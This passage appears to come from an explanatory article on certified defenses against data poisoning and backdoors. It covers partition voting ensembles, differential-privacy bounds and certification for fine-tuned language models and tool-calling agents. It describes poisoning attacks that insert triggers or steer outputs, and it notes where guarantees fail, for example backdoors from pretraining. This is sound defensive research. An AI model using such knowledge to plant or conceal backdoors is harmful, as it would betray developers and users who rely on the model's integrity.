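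It is better to use a detector that scores each example by itself, with a model and threshold fixed in advance from trusted data. Adding poison then can't change which clean examples are flagged, so the only effect on the filtered training set is the poison the detector misses. This requirement rules out detectors that learn from the suspect data, including RPP, GradSentry and most other high-recall detectors.

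### The price in accuracy

Each classifier sees only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. In Levine and Feizi's results, the median guarantee is the number of changes after which at least half of the test images still get the correct label.

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 changes |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
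| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A guarantee cannot exceed half the number of parts, but adding parts weakens the classifiers and makes the votes closer. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both accuracy and the guarantee. A vote of 180 to 40 is therefore realistic for digits but not for the median CIFAR-10 photograph.

If the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can learn features from all the images and use just its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version had 89% accuracy and tolerated a median of 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the analysis of this attack by calculating how many changed labels each classifier can withstand, instead of assuming that one can flip its vote.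 In some cases, ten parts analyzed this way gave stronger guarantees than 1,000 parts analyzed under the old assumption. Neither result covers an attacker who adds new images with triggers.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) drops the assumption that the trigger is harmless to a clean model. Its method trains on random samples of the data with added noise, and also adds noise to the test input. The guarantee holds under joint limits on the number of changed training examples, how much the attacker changes their inputs and their labels, and the size of the trigger at test time. It covers classifiers, and triggers only up to a chosen size.

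### A guarantee from private training

Differential privacy is another way to bound the effect of the remaining poison. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's data was in the training set, but a model that hardly depends on any one example is also hard to poison with a few bad ones. A common method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

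Training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Applying this rule $k$ times gives a bound for $k$ missed examples:

$$P(\text{backdoor works} \mid k \text{ missed}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P(\text{backdoor works} \mid \text{none missed})$$

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved an equivalent result from the attacker's side. If a non-negative score measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, changing $k$ examples cannot reduce the expected score below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value.

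Suppose a model trained without poison shows the attacker's behaviour on a triggered input with a probability of 1%. These are the upper bounds on that probability after the detector misses some poison:

| Missed examples | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | no limit |
| 20 | 7.4% | no limit |
| 40 | 55% | no limit |
| 70 | no limit | no limit |

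The bound weakens quickly because each additional missed example multiplies it by the same factor, whereas in majority voting each one only subtracts from the margin. At $\varepsilon = 1$, five missed examples make the bound useless. Reducing $\varepsilon$ helps, but it requires more noise and usually lowers accuracy.

Practical private training also allows a small probability $\delta$ that the basic rule fails, and this probability also grows with the number of changed examples. According to the formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), $k$ changed examples multiply $\delta$ by $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, ten changed examples raise $\delta$ to about 13%.

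These are worst cases, and the attacks that Ma and colleagues designed did less damage than their bound permits, so private training may protect better than the theory can prove. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the theory by analysing all the changed examples together instead of applying the one-example rule repeatedly, and can include a change to the test input. It also corrects an earlier analysis that had not allowed for the growing influence of several changed examples on each update. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the developer has to train many models to compute the guarantee.

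### Guarantees for language models

Voting is harder for a language model because the model produces a sequence of tokens, and changing one token affects all the later ones. There are also many harmless ways to phrase an answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes *stability*, meaning that no token changes, from *validity*, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

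Validity can tolerate more poison. In the example with 180 votes against 40, changing about 70 votes could make the runner-up win. If the harmful output starts with no votes, the attacker must move about 90 votes to it for it to overtake the leader.

Their largest test used agents that choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The theoretical maximum for 500 parts is about 250, so nearly all the copies must have agreed. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

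Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for ordinary conversation are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With nine changed examples, simple voting guaranteed that the first token of the response would stay the same for only 10% to 46% of prompts. Adding run-off elections raised this to 42% to 62%.

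The ensembles resisted actual attacks that used far more poison than the guarantee covers. When 10% of the preference data was poisoned to insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into responses, the highest attack success rate was 49% for a single model and 6% for the ensemble.

These guarantees cover only fine-tuning data. The copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could be in every copy and make them all vote for the attacker's output. Extending the method to pretraining would require training hundreds of models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text.
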